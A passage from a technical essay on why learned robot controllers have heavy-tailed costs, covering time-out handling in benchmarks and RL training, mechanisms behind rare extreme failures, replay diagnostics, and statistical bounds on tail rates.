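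An episode contains several items, and the clock restarts after each successful placement. Arkhangelskiy distinguishes three outcomes for an item. A placed item has an observed time. An item that falls outside the workspace, lies uncollected on the table at the end, or triggers a safety stop is a hard failure, and its time counts as infinite. If time runs out during an attempt, Arkhangelskiy censors the attempt at the time since the last placement. Because of the hard failures, the share of placed items levels off below 100%. In the restricted mean, each hard failure counts as 240 seconds, the cap.

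| Policy | Placed within 30 s | Restricted mean | Speed relative to human | Chance of beating human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |

Each of the three policies in the table ranks first on at least one score. SmolVLA was clearly the worst, with a restricted mean of 165.8 seconds. The third column of figures is the ratio of the human's restricted mean to the policy's, calculated for each kind of object and then averaged. The last column is the probability that a placement by the policy takes less time than one by the human.

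GR00T and OpenPI swap ranks because of small differences in averaging, and no test could tell them apart, so the swap means little. ACT made more very quick placements than the other two but also had more slow or failed ones, so its curve crosses theirs. The human is so fast that only the quickest placements can win, which favours ACT, while the restricted mean includes all the slow attempts. Controller B would likewise win most races against A despite its much worse tail.

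Changing the time limit also changes the scores. As Arkhangelskiy raised it from 30 to 240 seconds, the estimated number of items per hour fell and the estimated time between failures rose, for the same recorded behaviour. A team that reports only one of these numbers, at one limit, is therefore favouring one kind of policy.

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person steering the same arm, with restricted mean times of 77 seconds against 10.5, so the hardware doesn't explain the gap. Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* also gives hourly rates of 64 items for the best policy, 330 for a person steering the arm, and 1,331 for a person using their hands, which is about 21 times the policy's rate. These figures all come from one task and from policies trained with standard recipes, and a team that tuned a policy for the task might do considerably better.

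### Whether a timed-out robot was making progress

Time-outs ended between 64% and 89% of PhAIL episodes, depending on the policy, so the results lean heavily on how one interprets them. Arkhangelskiy treats time-outs as slow but recoverable attempts, in which "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". (A table caption in the same paper contradicts this by counting everything unfinished at the limit as a hard failure.)

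The assumption is plausible in many cases. A typical episode has eight items and a four-minute limit, and the best policy moves about half of them. If the robot placed its fourth item 20 seconds before the end, it probably ran out of time for the fifth. But a robot that has placed nothing for three minutes may be closing its gripper on the same empty patch of the bin over and over. (The section "How a learned controller comes to have heavy-tailed costs" covers why learned policies loop.) Such a robot will never finish, and neither will one that has thrown a battery on the floor, but only the thrown battery counts as a hard failure. The reported rates, 3.5% to 5.7% of items lost outside the workspace and up to 12.2% of episodes ending in a safety stop, are therefore lower bounds on the failures that more time would not fix.

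The restricted mean has a different weakness, because it may make the policies look faster than they are. A slow start to an episode leaves less time for the later items, so the time limit tends to cut off attempts in slow episodes. The Kaplan–Meier method then fills in the missing time from attempts in other episodes. But times within an episode are strongly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, so the unfinished attempt would probably have taken longer than the attempts used to estimate it. The robot may also pick up the easy items first and leave the awkward ones for last, which would add to the bias. Arkhangelskiy calculates the confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, which accounts for the correlation in the width of the intervals but does not remove the bias. If anything, "seven times slower" probably understates how slow the policies are.

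Positronic Robotics publishes video and sensor records of every episode, so anyone can partly check whether a timed-out trial needed more time. A reviewer could watch the last 30 seconds before each time-out to see whether the robot was approaching or holding an item. For the docking robot, a log of its distance to the charger would be enough. If the distance was shrinking at the time-out, more time might have helped. If it had gone up and down for a minute and a half, the trial looks more like a hard failure. Letting some timed-out trials continue is the stronger test, since a robot can appear busy without making progress.

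### Time limits in training

Training also uses time limits, mainly so that the robot practises from many starting points instead of spending hours in one situation. These limits can distort what the policy learns.

Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the policy can expect from there on. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a factor γ per step. Instead of waiting for the trial to end, the algorithm takes a step, receives a reward *r*, and moves its estimate for the old state towards a target that includes its own estimate for the new state *s*′:

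$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s').$$

This is called bootstrapping. At a true end, such as a fall, there is no future reward, so the target is just *r*. It is a mistake to use *r* alone when the trial stopped only because it reached the time limit.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it can walk forever, the value of its state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as the end of the task uses a target of 1 at the last step instead of 100. The robot may be in the same posture at that step as in the middle of a trial, in which case the algorithm gets conflicting targets for one state and learns a value between them.

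When each step carries a penalty, as in docking, the error goes the other way. A robot that loses 1 point per second stops losing points at the time limit, so a state from which it is unlikely to dock looks better than it is. An algorithm with this fault underestimates the penalty for stalling, which is a problem in a controller that should avoid time-outs.

In 2017, Pardo and colleagues proposed a remedy for each of two kinds of time limit. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping at the cut-off. With this change, their simulated hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the limit is a real part of the task, the policy should observe how much time remains. The docking robot's battery is a real limit, but the 120-second cut-off is not.

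Giving a policy the time remaining can make it take more risks as the deadline approaches. Pardo and colleagues built a small simulation of a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward 50% of the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. A policy given the time remaining learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left. This was the best strategy for its reward, which was given only for reaching the exit and included no extra penalty for a crash. A designer who adds a deadline therefore needs to make the penalty for a collision much larger than the penalty for arriving late.

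The fix took years to spread. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at the limit significantly improved simulated walkers, especially those that reached the limit often, and noted that researchers often overlooked this or didn't document it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm handled time limits correctly. The maintainers of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, then split its single "done" signal into the two that Gymnasium uses. They rejected less disruptive designs because those would have let old code keep running with the error.

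*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and time-out the most consequential implementation detail. It is still easy to bootstrap from the wrong state, because fast simulators reset automatically and return the first observation of the next trial. The simulation library *Jaxnasium* (2026) keeps the last observation of the old trial for bootstrapping.

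In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) found the same problem in simulated legged robots. Their algorithm reuses stored steps many times, so a value calculated at the time-out soon goes out of date. They instead store the last state and recalculate its value with the current policy at each use. With this and three other changes, the algorithm matched the performance of the field's usual one on seven robots, though the comparison does not show how much the time-out fix contributed.

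*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets trials run past the nominal limit until the remaining rewards can barely affect the return. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps keep the discounted sum of the omitted rewards below 1.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained robots with a constant penalty per step until they reached a goal, and concluded that the time limit should be a tunable setting of the learning method rather than a fixed part of the problem. Learning worked when the untrained policy reached the goal often enough by chance.

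By contrast, a team should fix the test limit, and the score for trials that reach it, before the first trial, because anyone who tunes the limit after seeing the results can choose the winner. For example, if B's four stalled robots would never dock, B averages 19.5 seconds with a 300-second limit, which is faster than A, but 20.5 seconds with a 350-second limit, which is slower than A.

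## How a learned controller comes to have heavy-tailed costs

A time limit and a scoring rule determine how to count the four time-outs of Controller B, the learned policy in the invented docking example, but do not explain why they happened. Ordinary differences between trials usually change the docking time by only a few seconds. A heavy tail arises when something in the controller or its training occasionally turns a small difference into a very large cost.

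At least six mechanisms can give a learned controller heavy-tailed costs, and they need different fixes. A better sensor helps if noise causes the heavy tail, but not if the robot keeps repeating the same failed manoeuvre.

### Errors that grow until the robot recovers

Suppose a robot steers by camera and learned from pictures taken close to its path. The further it strays, the less familiar the view becomes and the worse it steers, which increases the error further. The error grows by a fixed percentage per second until the robot happens to see a landmark it can use.

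Let the cost start at *c*₀ and grow at rate *g*, so that it is *c*₀e^(*gt*) after *t* seconds. Let recovery come at random at a constant rate *r*, so that the chance of still being off course after *t* seconds is e^(−*rt*). The cost exceeds *c* only if recovery takes longer than ln(*c*/*c*₀)/*g* seconds, which gives

$$P(C > c) = \exp\left(-\frac{r}{g}\ln\frac{c}{c_0}\right) = \left(\frac{c}{c_0}\right)^{-r/g}.$$

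This is a power law with tail index *r*/*g*. The cost is heavy-tailed because it grows exponentially during the wait, even though the waiting time itself is not heavy-tailed. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of how power laws arise, calls this a combination of exponentials. It mentions Reed and Hughes's suggestion that the same process may explain city sizes and incomes.

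With *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.75 per second, the cost doubles every 1.4 seconds and recovery takes 1.3 seconds on average. The median excursion multiplies the cost by 1.6, but the tail index is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so the variance is infinite. One excursion in 32 has a cost above 10*c*₀, and one in 1,000 has a cost above 100*c*₀. Doubling the recovery rate or halving the growth rate raises the index to 3, and then only one excursion in a million has a cost above 100*c*₀.

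Lost sensor readings can have the same effect. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) analyzes a system whose error doubles at every step without a reading. If each reading goes missing with probability *p*, a run of *s* missing readings has probability *p*ˢ and multiplies the squared error by 4ˢ. The expected squared error is therefore a sum of terms (4*p*)ˢ, which diverges once *p* reaches 1/4.

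Such a system can appear to work normally. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) studied a standard method of tracking a system's state when readings go missing at random, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. Under the usual technical conditions, the uncertainty of the estimate settles into a stable distribution as long as some readings arrive. But below a critical arrival rate, that distribution may have no finite mean. An engineer could watch the estimate recover after every gap without suspecting that its average error is infinite.

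In a log, this mechanism appears as an error that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and then drops, with a similar slope from one bad trial to the next. However, the mechanism explains B's time-outs poorly, because the docking cost is time, and recovery time has an ordinary exponential tail. At *r* = 0.75, practically no excursion would last 120 seconds. The growing error could cause a time-out only by taking the robot somewhere it cannot recover from.

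### Feedback of varying strength

The error does not have to grow steadily. At each step, a controller in effect multiplies the current error by some factor, which is below 1 if the correction helps and above 1 if it makes matters worse. In a learned policy this factor can vary a lot, because the policy may respond differently to the same error on a shiny floor than on a dull one. New noise also enters at every step, so the error follows

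$$y_{t+1} = \alpha_t\,y_t + \beta_t ,$$

where α is the random factor and β the new noise. Kesten analysed this process in 1973, and Patzelt (2014), in *Instability and Information*, a physics dissertation on balancing and financial markets, summarises the result. If the mean of ln|α| is negative, the error settles into a stable distribution. Under mild further conditions, this distribution has a power-law tail, and its index is the positive number *k* for which

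$$\mathbb{E}\,|\alpha|^{k} = 1 .$$

Suppose α is lognormal, and ln α has mean −*m* and variance *s*. Then E[α^*k*] = exp(−*mk* + *sk*²/2), which equals 1 when *k* is 2*m*/*s*, the tail index. If *m* and *s* are both 0.1, the index is 2. Squaring the error halves the index to 1, so a squared-error cost, the usual choice in control engineering, has no finite mean.

This controller would appear to work well in most tests. Its median step shrinks the error by about 10%, and on average a step multiplies the error by 0.95. But 38% of steps enlarge the error, and occasionally many of them occur in a row. Either halving the variance or doubling *m* raises the index to 4. Raising the gain to strengthen corrections may also make them more variable, in which case the tail might not improve.

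The log of such a controller has long quiet stretches and irregular bursts. The factors in a bad trial come from the same distribution as those in a good one but occur in an unlucky order, so looking for a single step where the controller "went wrong" is usually a waste of time.

### Starts of unequal difficulty

Time-outs can also occur when no error grows. Suppose a robot makes repeated attempts to line up with its charger, each succeeding with probability *p*. The chance of needing more than *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. If *p* depends on where the robot starts, and is uniform between 0 and 1 across starts, the chance over all trials is

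$$P(N > n) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The robot has an even chance of success on its first attempt, but the tail index is 1, so the mean number of attempts is infinite. The hardest starts cause the heavy tail. If no start had a success chance below 10%, the tail would soon fall exponentially. If the density of starts were proportional to the success chance *p*, very hard starts would be scarcer, the chance of failing the first *n* attempts would be 2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), and the index would be 2.

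The same result follows from the average number of attempts at a given start, which is 1/*p*. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the reciprocal of a quantity has a power-law tail if the quantity can come arbitrarily close to zero with non-vanishing density. (It gives the exponent as 2, because it describes the density, whose exponent is one more than the tail index.)

In the uniform case, a robot that has failed *n* times succeeds on its next attempt with probability 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in two at first and one in ten after eight failures. In a log pooled over many trials, robots would therefore seem to get worse as they go on, even though each robot's chance stays the same, because the trials with easy starts have already finished.

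Aimless wandering gives an even heavier tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the distribution of the time a walker takes to first return to its starting point if it steps left or right at random. About one walker in 13 has not returned after 100 steps, and one in 125 has not returned after 10,000, which corresponds to a tail index of 1/2. A robot that has lost sight of its charger and drifts along a corridor would have a similar distribution of search times.

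Many learned policies can repeat a failed attempt instead of getting a new chance to succeed. A deterministic, memoryless policy always gives the same action for the same observation, regardless of earlier observations. If a robot with such a policy returns to exactly the same state, and its surroundings are also deterministic, it will repeat the same actions forever. When a robot arm closes its gripper on an empty patch of a bin, its camera image is almost the same afterwards, so it tries the same grasp. In the real world, noise can break the loop. If each pass has a 1% chance of breaking it, the robot needs 100 passes on average to escape.

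Memory could help by recording what the policy has already tried, but it does not rule out loops. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with internal memory on mazes and simple video games, using two training methods and three network designs, and ran each policy repeatedly on the same task. The trained policies settled into stable cycles and soon returned to the same cycle after a disturbance to the agent's position or memory, whereas in randomly initialised networks small disturbances grew.

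Those cycles were successful behaviour, so their stability helped, but the same stability would be harmful in a cycle that misses the goal, because small disturbances would not free the robot. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not study stalls, but it is a reason not to count on noise to end a loop.

B's results would fit a mixture of starts fairly well. The six slow dockings may have taken several passes, and the four time-outs may have come from the hardest starts. But other mechanisms could produce the same durations, so a log of positions would be more informative than a log of times.

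### Adaptation that removes its own evidence

Some controllers keep learning while they run. For example, a docking robot might re-estimate how much its wheels slip by comparing the motion it commanded with the motion it measured. The better it docks, the less it moves, so it has less data for estimating slip.

Patzelt studied a simple version of this problem. The distance from the target, *y*, changes by an unknown factor α at each step, and noise β is added. The controller estimates α from its two latest observations and subtracts the movement it predicts. Working through the algebra, the error of its estimate is

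$$\tilde{\alpha}_{t+1} - \alpha = \frac{\beta_{t-1}}{y_{t-1}} .$$

If the noise is about 1 unit, the estimate is off by about 0.1 when the system is 10 units from its target, and by about 10 when it is 0.1 units away. The next correction multiplies the current distance by this wrong estimate:

$$y_{t+1} = -\frac{\beta_{t-1}}{y_{t-1}}\,y_t + \beta_t .$$

Good control therefore brings the system into the region where the estimate is least accurate. The distance from the target has a tail index of 1 for any true α, however small the noise. In Patzelt's simulations, estimating from *m* time steps instead of two gave a tail index of *m* − 1, so a longer memory makes the tail lighter.

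Patzelt developed this model to explain how people balance things. Seven people used a computer mouse to keep a cursor close to a target that moved away from it ever faster. Their errors had power-law tails with indices between two and four, and some were more than ten times the standard deviation. A more realistic version of the model, with a reaction time of about a fifth of a second and a gradually fading memory, reproduced the tails closely. Because the data and the model both concern people, they show that the mechanism is plausible but not that it is common in learned controllers.

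Even the human data have a rival explanation. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* fitted a different model, in which the controller acts only some of the time. The best-fitting settings lay close to the point where the system becomes unstable, and this might produce the heavy tails. Patzelt objects that people in these experiments kept control for minutes, even when the target received extra random pushes, which is hard to reconcile with being close to losing control. Another group had also found heavier tails in easier tasks.

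Patzelt claims more broadly that people keep their average error low in a way that also produces rare, extreme errors. In the model, the variance of the error is lowest when the memory is about as long as the reaction time, and the tail index at that length is just below 4. A longer memory gives a lighter tail but a larger variance. Even a controller given the true parameter does worse on average than the adaptive one, because it doesn't exploit short-lived trends.

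To test the claim, Patzelt randomly assigned 20 people to two groups and kept the results of 17. One group had to minimise the standard deviation of the error, and the other its kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much rare large values dominate, and is 3 for a normal distribution. The medians on the fourth day were as follows.

| Goal | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low standard deviation | 1 mm | 5.3 |
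| Low kurtosis | 9.2 mm | 2.7 |

Kurtosis compares a person's largest errors only with that person's ordinary ones, so these results are weaker evidence of the predicted trade-off than they appear. An error of 9 mm was ordinary in the second group but would have been a nine-standard-deviation event in the first. The second group had few unusual errors largely because its large errors were routine, for example when people let the target drift slowly between the edges of the screen. If harm began at 20 mm, the first group would almost certainly have been safer. A power-law tail eventually exceeds a normal one, but the medians do not show whether that happens within the 365 mm of the screen.

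Practice also improved both measures in the first group. Over the four days, the standard deviation fell and the median tail index in single trials rose from 2.7 to 3.6. So the experiment supports a trade-off in the shape of the error distribution between two trained groups, but not the idea that every reduction in average error makes extreme errors more likely. A controller that is still far from its best can improve on both, as Zhang and colleagues' insulin controller did.

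The sign to look for in an adaptive controller's log is an estimate that starts to jump around just before a burst, while the error is still very small. One fix is to make the controller ignore small errors. When Patzelt's model did nothing below a set threshold, its tails became much lighter.

### Learned feedback that destabilises the machine

A policy can also be wrong from the moment training ends. Suppose a cart's position error changes by the command it receives, so the true effect of a unit command is 1, but the learner has to estimate this effect from noisy data. If the estimate is *b̂*, the learner will command −*y*/*b̂* to remove an error *y*, which leaves *y*(1 − 1/*b̂*). An estimate of 0.8 leaves a quarter of the error, with the sign reversed, and the cart soon settles. An estimate of 0.4 leaves −1.5*y*, so the error changes sign and grows by half at every step, reaching about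 58 times its original size after ten steps.

In this invented example, the cart is unstable whenever the estimate is below 0.5. If the estimate is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, that happens in about one training run in 160. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation and reduce the risk to about one in 3.5 million, but no amount of data would reduce it to zero.

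Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, make the same point about linear controllers learned from finite, noisy data. They give an example with a system that would settle down if left alone. The learned controller made its state grow exponentially. It updated its gains only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a bad gain stayed in use for as long as the whole run up to that point. (Their remedy, switching to a trusted controller, belongs under "Limiting cost and delay while the controller runs".)

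In this case, whether a policy is dangerous depends on chance in the training run rather than in the trial. A team may test one policy 1,000 times and find nothing wrong, then get a dangerous policy from the same training procedure the following week. In the bad policy's logs, the error grows from the start of nearly every trial, often alternating in sign.

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations, has a related problem. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where it has less to copy, so it makes a larger mistake. This compounding is fairly mild when the actions are discrete, such as chess moves. Existing theory shows that the error grows no faster than a power of the number of steps, and that training with a suitable loss removes the compounding in some cases. But those results require the policy to match the expert's action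 exactly most of the time, and a policy with continuous actions, such as steering angles, can come arbitrarily close without ever doing so.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the continuous case can be far worse. They considered machines in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially fast, both when left alone and when the expert is in control. The learner sees only demonstrations and does not know how the machine responds to commands. For some problems of this kind, every method that produces a smooth policy, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, has an expected error of at least

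$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, ε*ₙ* is the error achievable on the expert's own path with *n* demonstrations, *L* and *M* limit how steep and how curved the policy can be, and *C* is a constant. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200, though the second term caps the bound.

The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which machine it is controlling. Each expert's policy stabilises its own machine but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would keep both machines stable, but it would imitate the expert badly. Any feedback the learner adopts to copy the expert makes at least one of the machines unstable.

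Simulations on such a system agreed with the theory. The errors of an ordinary imitator grew strongly over time. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it did better still when it committed to blocks of four or eight actions at a time. Committing to blocks, known as action chunking, leaves a faulty feedback rule fewer chances to amplify an error. Sending random commands or no commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end both methods did better than every learned policy.

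Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can avoid exponentially compounding errors in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes changing how the robot acts and what data it learns from, since a different learning procedure alone would not help.

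These are worst-case results, and they do not show how many real tasks behave this way. Exponential growth also produces a power law only if it stops at a random time, as in the first mechanism. If an error grew by 5% per step and the robot had a 5% chance of recovering at each step, the tail index would be about 1.05, just above the threshold of 1 for a finite mean.

### Training for the mean alone

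Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average score, so two policies with the same average rank equally, however different their tails. Training can also miss a tail that does affect the average. If one trial in 1,000 is a disaster and each update uses 200 trials, about four updates in five include no disasters.

There is a setting in which optimising the mean provably makes the tail heavy. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses by not always choosing the best option. The best algorithms keep the mean regret over *T* rounds to about the logarithm of *T*. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that, for essentially all continuous payoff distributions, any algorithm optimised in this sense has

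$$P(\text{regret} > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for large *x*, up to a fixed fraction of *T*. (The approximation concerns the exponent, so the actual probabilities can differ by a sizeable factor.)

A large regret is most likely to come from bad luck at the beginning. If the best option happens to give low rewards in its first few trials, the algorithm then rarely chooses it and so gathers little of the evidence that would correct the mistake. A delivery robot choosing between two routes could similarly avoid the better one if someone happened to be blocking it the first two times the robot tried it.

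These runs barely affect the mean. A disaster with a cost of about *T* and a probability of about 1/*T* adds only about 1 to the mean, however long the run. Removing such disasters requires more exploration, which does raise the mean. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + *b* times as much gives a tail index of 1 + *b*, so doubling exploration gives an index of 2. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. If payoffs vary more than the algorithm was designed for, the mean regret of an optimised algorithm can grow almost in proportion to *T*.

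This theorem is about bandits, and nobody should read an index of 1 into a walking robot because of it. What carries over is the arithmetic of rare disasters, which applies to any average. For a fixed policy, the mean objective does not produce an expensive trial by itself. It leaves the other mechanisms in place when removing them would cost more on average than it saves. ("Training a policy to reduce its worst costs" covers objectives and constraints that take the tail into account.)

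### Why every measured tail stops

If a trial's cost is its duration, a time limit caps that cost, so the logged costs have a finite mean and variance. The same is true of other costs if each step adds at most a fixed amount and the number of steps is limited, as in the navigation tests of He and colleagues. A motor's maximum force and the walls of a room impose further limits. Patzelt notes that such saturation can prevent one kind of bursting from producing a power law at all.

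The infinite values in the derivations therefore describe what would happen without the cap. In practice, an infinite value means that the result depends on where the cap is set. The next table shows the earlier examples of growing error with index 1.5 and starts of unequal difficulty, now with a cap. Costs are multiples of *c*₀, and a trial that reaches the cap is recorded as costing the cap value.

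| Cap | Growing error: mean | Growing error: standard deviation | Unequal starts: mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 19.7 | 9.8 |

As the time limit increases, the mean cost of the growing error soon levels off, but its standard deviation keeps rising. With unequal starts, the mean keeps rising too. A statistic that rises with every increase in the time limit is a useful warning of a heavy tail, and it makes little sense to report it without the limit.

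A time limit can also change the shape of the tail. In the first mechanism, a ten-second limit stops about one excursion in 1,800 before the robot recovers, and all of these have the same cost, 148*c*₀. If growth is irregular and the limit stops every trial at the same moment, there may be no power law. As *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) explains, a quantity that grows by random percentages has a lognormal distribution at a fixed time, but a power-law tail if the stopping time is random and exponentially distributed.

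A tail can also seem to stop for other reasons. In Patzelt's balancing data, the plots bent downwards at the largest errors, as if there were an upper limit, but the few largest values all came from one burst, and where the bend fell depended on the recording's length.

Controller B's 120-second limit is only ten times the average duration of an ordinary docking. Many distributions look alike over so short a range, so the shape of B's tail is not enough to determine its cause.

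### Replaying the worst trials

Replaying bad trials with controlled changes is a better way to find the cause. This works best in a simulator, and the log must contain the start state, the random seed, the policy's internal memory and any quantities the controller estimates as it runs. On a real robot, a team can return it to the logged start state and repeat the trial several times, which is cruder but often enough.

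1. Replay each bad trial exactly. If the high cost does not recur, the log is missing something, and a common culprit is the timing of messages between the sensors and the controller.

2. Keep the start and change the noise, perhaps 50 times. If nearly every replay is bad, the cause is the start or the policy. If only a few are, look for an error that grew by chance. Do the same with some ordinary trials for comparison, because trials chosen for being the worst will tend to look better the second time even if nothing has changed.

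3. For starts that stay bad, try policies from other training runs of the same recipe. If only one policy fails, it probably has bad gains or has copied its expert badly. If they all fail, the start itself is hard, or the recipe has a weakness that every run shares.

4. Run each bad trial twice with the same noise, moving the robot by a millimetre in the second run, and measure how the distance δ between the two runs changes over *K* steps. Li and colleagues use essentially this measure, which is roughly

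$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

A negative λ means the second run returns to the path of the first, so a robot going in circles is in a stable loop. A positive λ means small errors grow. If they grow by a similar factor at every step, the likely cause is the first mechanism or unstable feedback. If they grow at some steps and shrink at others, the likely cause is feedback of varying strength.

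5. If the controller adapts while it runs, fix its estimates at their values from an ordinary trial and replay the burst. If the burst disappears, the adaptation caused it.

6. Work out how much the mean would fall if the bad trials had gone normally. No replay can show the effect of the training objective, but this figure shows how much the objective had to gain. If B's four time-outs had taken 12 seconds each, its mean would have been 13.7 seconds instead of 15.9. That is a saving of 14%, so training for the mean had a fair incentive to remove them and probably isn't the whole explanation.

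If the docking team finds that all four of B's time-outs recur in nearly every replay, with a negative λ, the robot is looping from certain starts. The team should add those starts to the training or give the policy a way to detect that it is repeating itself. If the time-outs recur in only one or two replays out of 50 and λ is positive before the robot gets lost, more training from those starts will probably help little. The team would do better to find out what makes the error grow and how the robot could recover sooner.

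## Estimating the tail from a limited number of trials

Controller B is the learned policy in the invented docking example. Replaying its four time-outs may show what caused them, but not how often the robot will stall next month. To estimate that, the team has 200 trials, of which only ten were slow. Some statements about the tail follow from the trials alone, while others also need a known maximum cost or an assumption about the tail's shape.

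### What the largest observed cost shows

Controller A, the hand-written one, took at most 30 seconds in its 200 trials. If it docks once more under the same conditions, each of the 201 trials is equally likely to be the slowest, so the new one has a chance of 1/201, or about 0.5%, of setting a record. In general, the next trial exceeds the maximum of *n* like trials with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. (Ties can make it lower.)

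This offers limited reassurance because a robot in service docks many times. The chance that at least one of the next *m* trials sets a record is up to *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is 50% for the next 200 dockings and 83% for the next 1,000. The maximum also does not show how far a record might exceed 30 seconds.

The figure 1/(*n* + 1) is an average over all the tests the team might have run, including unlucky ones that missed the whole tail. To guard against an unlucky test, the team can ask how likely the maximum is to lie beyond a given quantile. It falls short of the 99th percentile only if every trial does, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that it does not, this must be at most 0.05, so

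$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 ,$$

which means 299 trials. The 99.9th percentile takes 2,995. With 200 trials, the team can be 95% confident only that the maximum lies beyond the 98.5th percentile.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2023) applies this formula to the time a controller needs to compute its next command. An engineer records that time in *N* randomly chosen situations. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, at most a fraction ε of situations would take longer than the slowest one recorded. This bound applies to situations drawn in the same way as the test, so a robot that works mostly in harder situations could exceed the recorded maximum far more often.

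Ranks other than the maximum are also useful. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses a statistical result from 1945 to choose the right rank for any quantile. About ten of 200 trials should lie above B's true 0.95 quantile, and the chance that fewer than five do is 2.6%, so the fifth-slowest trial is an upper bound with at least 95% confidence. That trial is B's slowest completed docking, which took at least 70 seconds. The bound doesn't require a maximum cost or an assumption about the tail's shape.

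### Intervals for time-out rates

B timed out in four of its 200 trials, or 2%, but its true time-out rate could be lower or higher. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, runs from about 0.55%, the rate at which four or more time-outs would have a 2.5% chance, to about 5.0%, the rate at which four or fewer would. If the robot docks ten times a day, it might stall as rarely as once every 18 days or as often as every other day.

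When there are no time-outs in *n* trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the time-out rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. The bound is about 1% for 300 trials without a time-out, and about 1.5% for A's 200. The ranges for A and B overlap. If both controllers had the same time-out rate, all four time-outs would occur with B about 6% of the time, so these trials are only suggestive evidence that B stalls more often.

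A less extreme event can give stronger evidence, because it happens more often. Suppose B's six slow dockings all took more than 40 seconds. B then has ten trials above 40 seconds and A has none, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,150 tests. The team must choose the 40-second threshold before seeing the data, though, because if it tries enough thresholds, one will usually favour the controller it prefers.

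Some common confidence intervals are unreliable for rare events. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width when there are no failures. Vincent and colleagues note that several popular alternatives, including Wilson's, do not guarantee their stated confidence either.

A later paper, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), uses a tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence level exact. The researchers tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with other objects. At 95% confidence, its success rates were at least 3.5% and 64.1%, whereas Clopper–Pearson would give 2.8% for the first. The gain matters mostly in small tests,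 and because of the random number, two analysts can get slightly different bounds from the same data.

All these intervals assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues note that a team can break this assumption, for example, by running trials until enough go well or by testing while the sun sets and the light changes. A shared cause also breaks it, so the 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout were closer to one trial of a blackout than to 829 trials.

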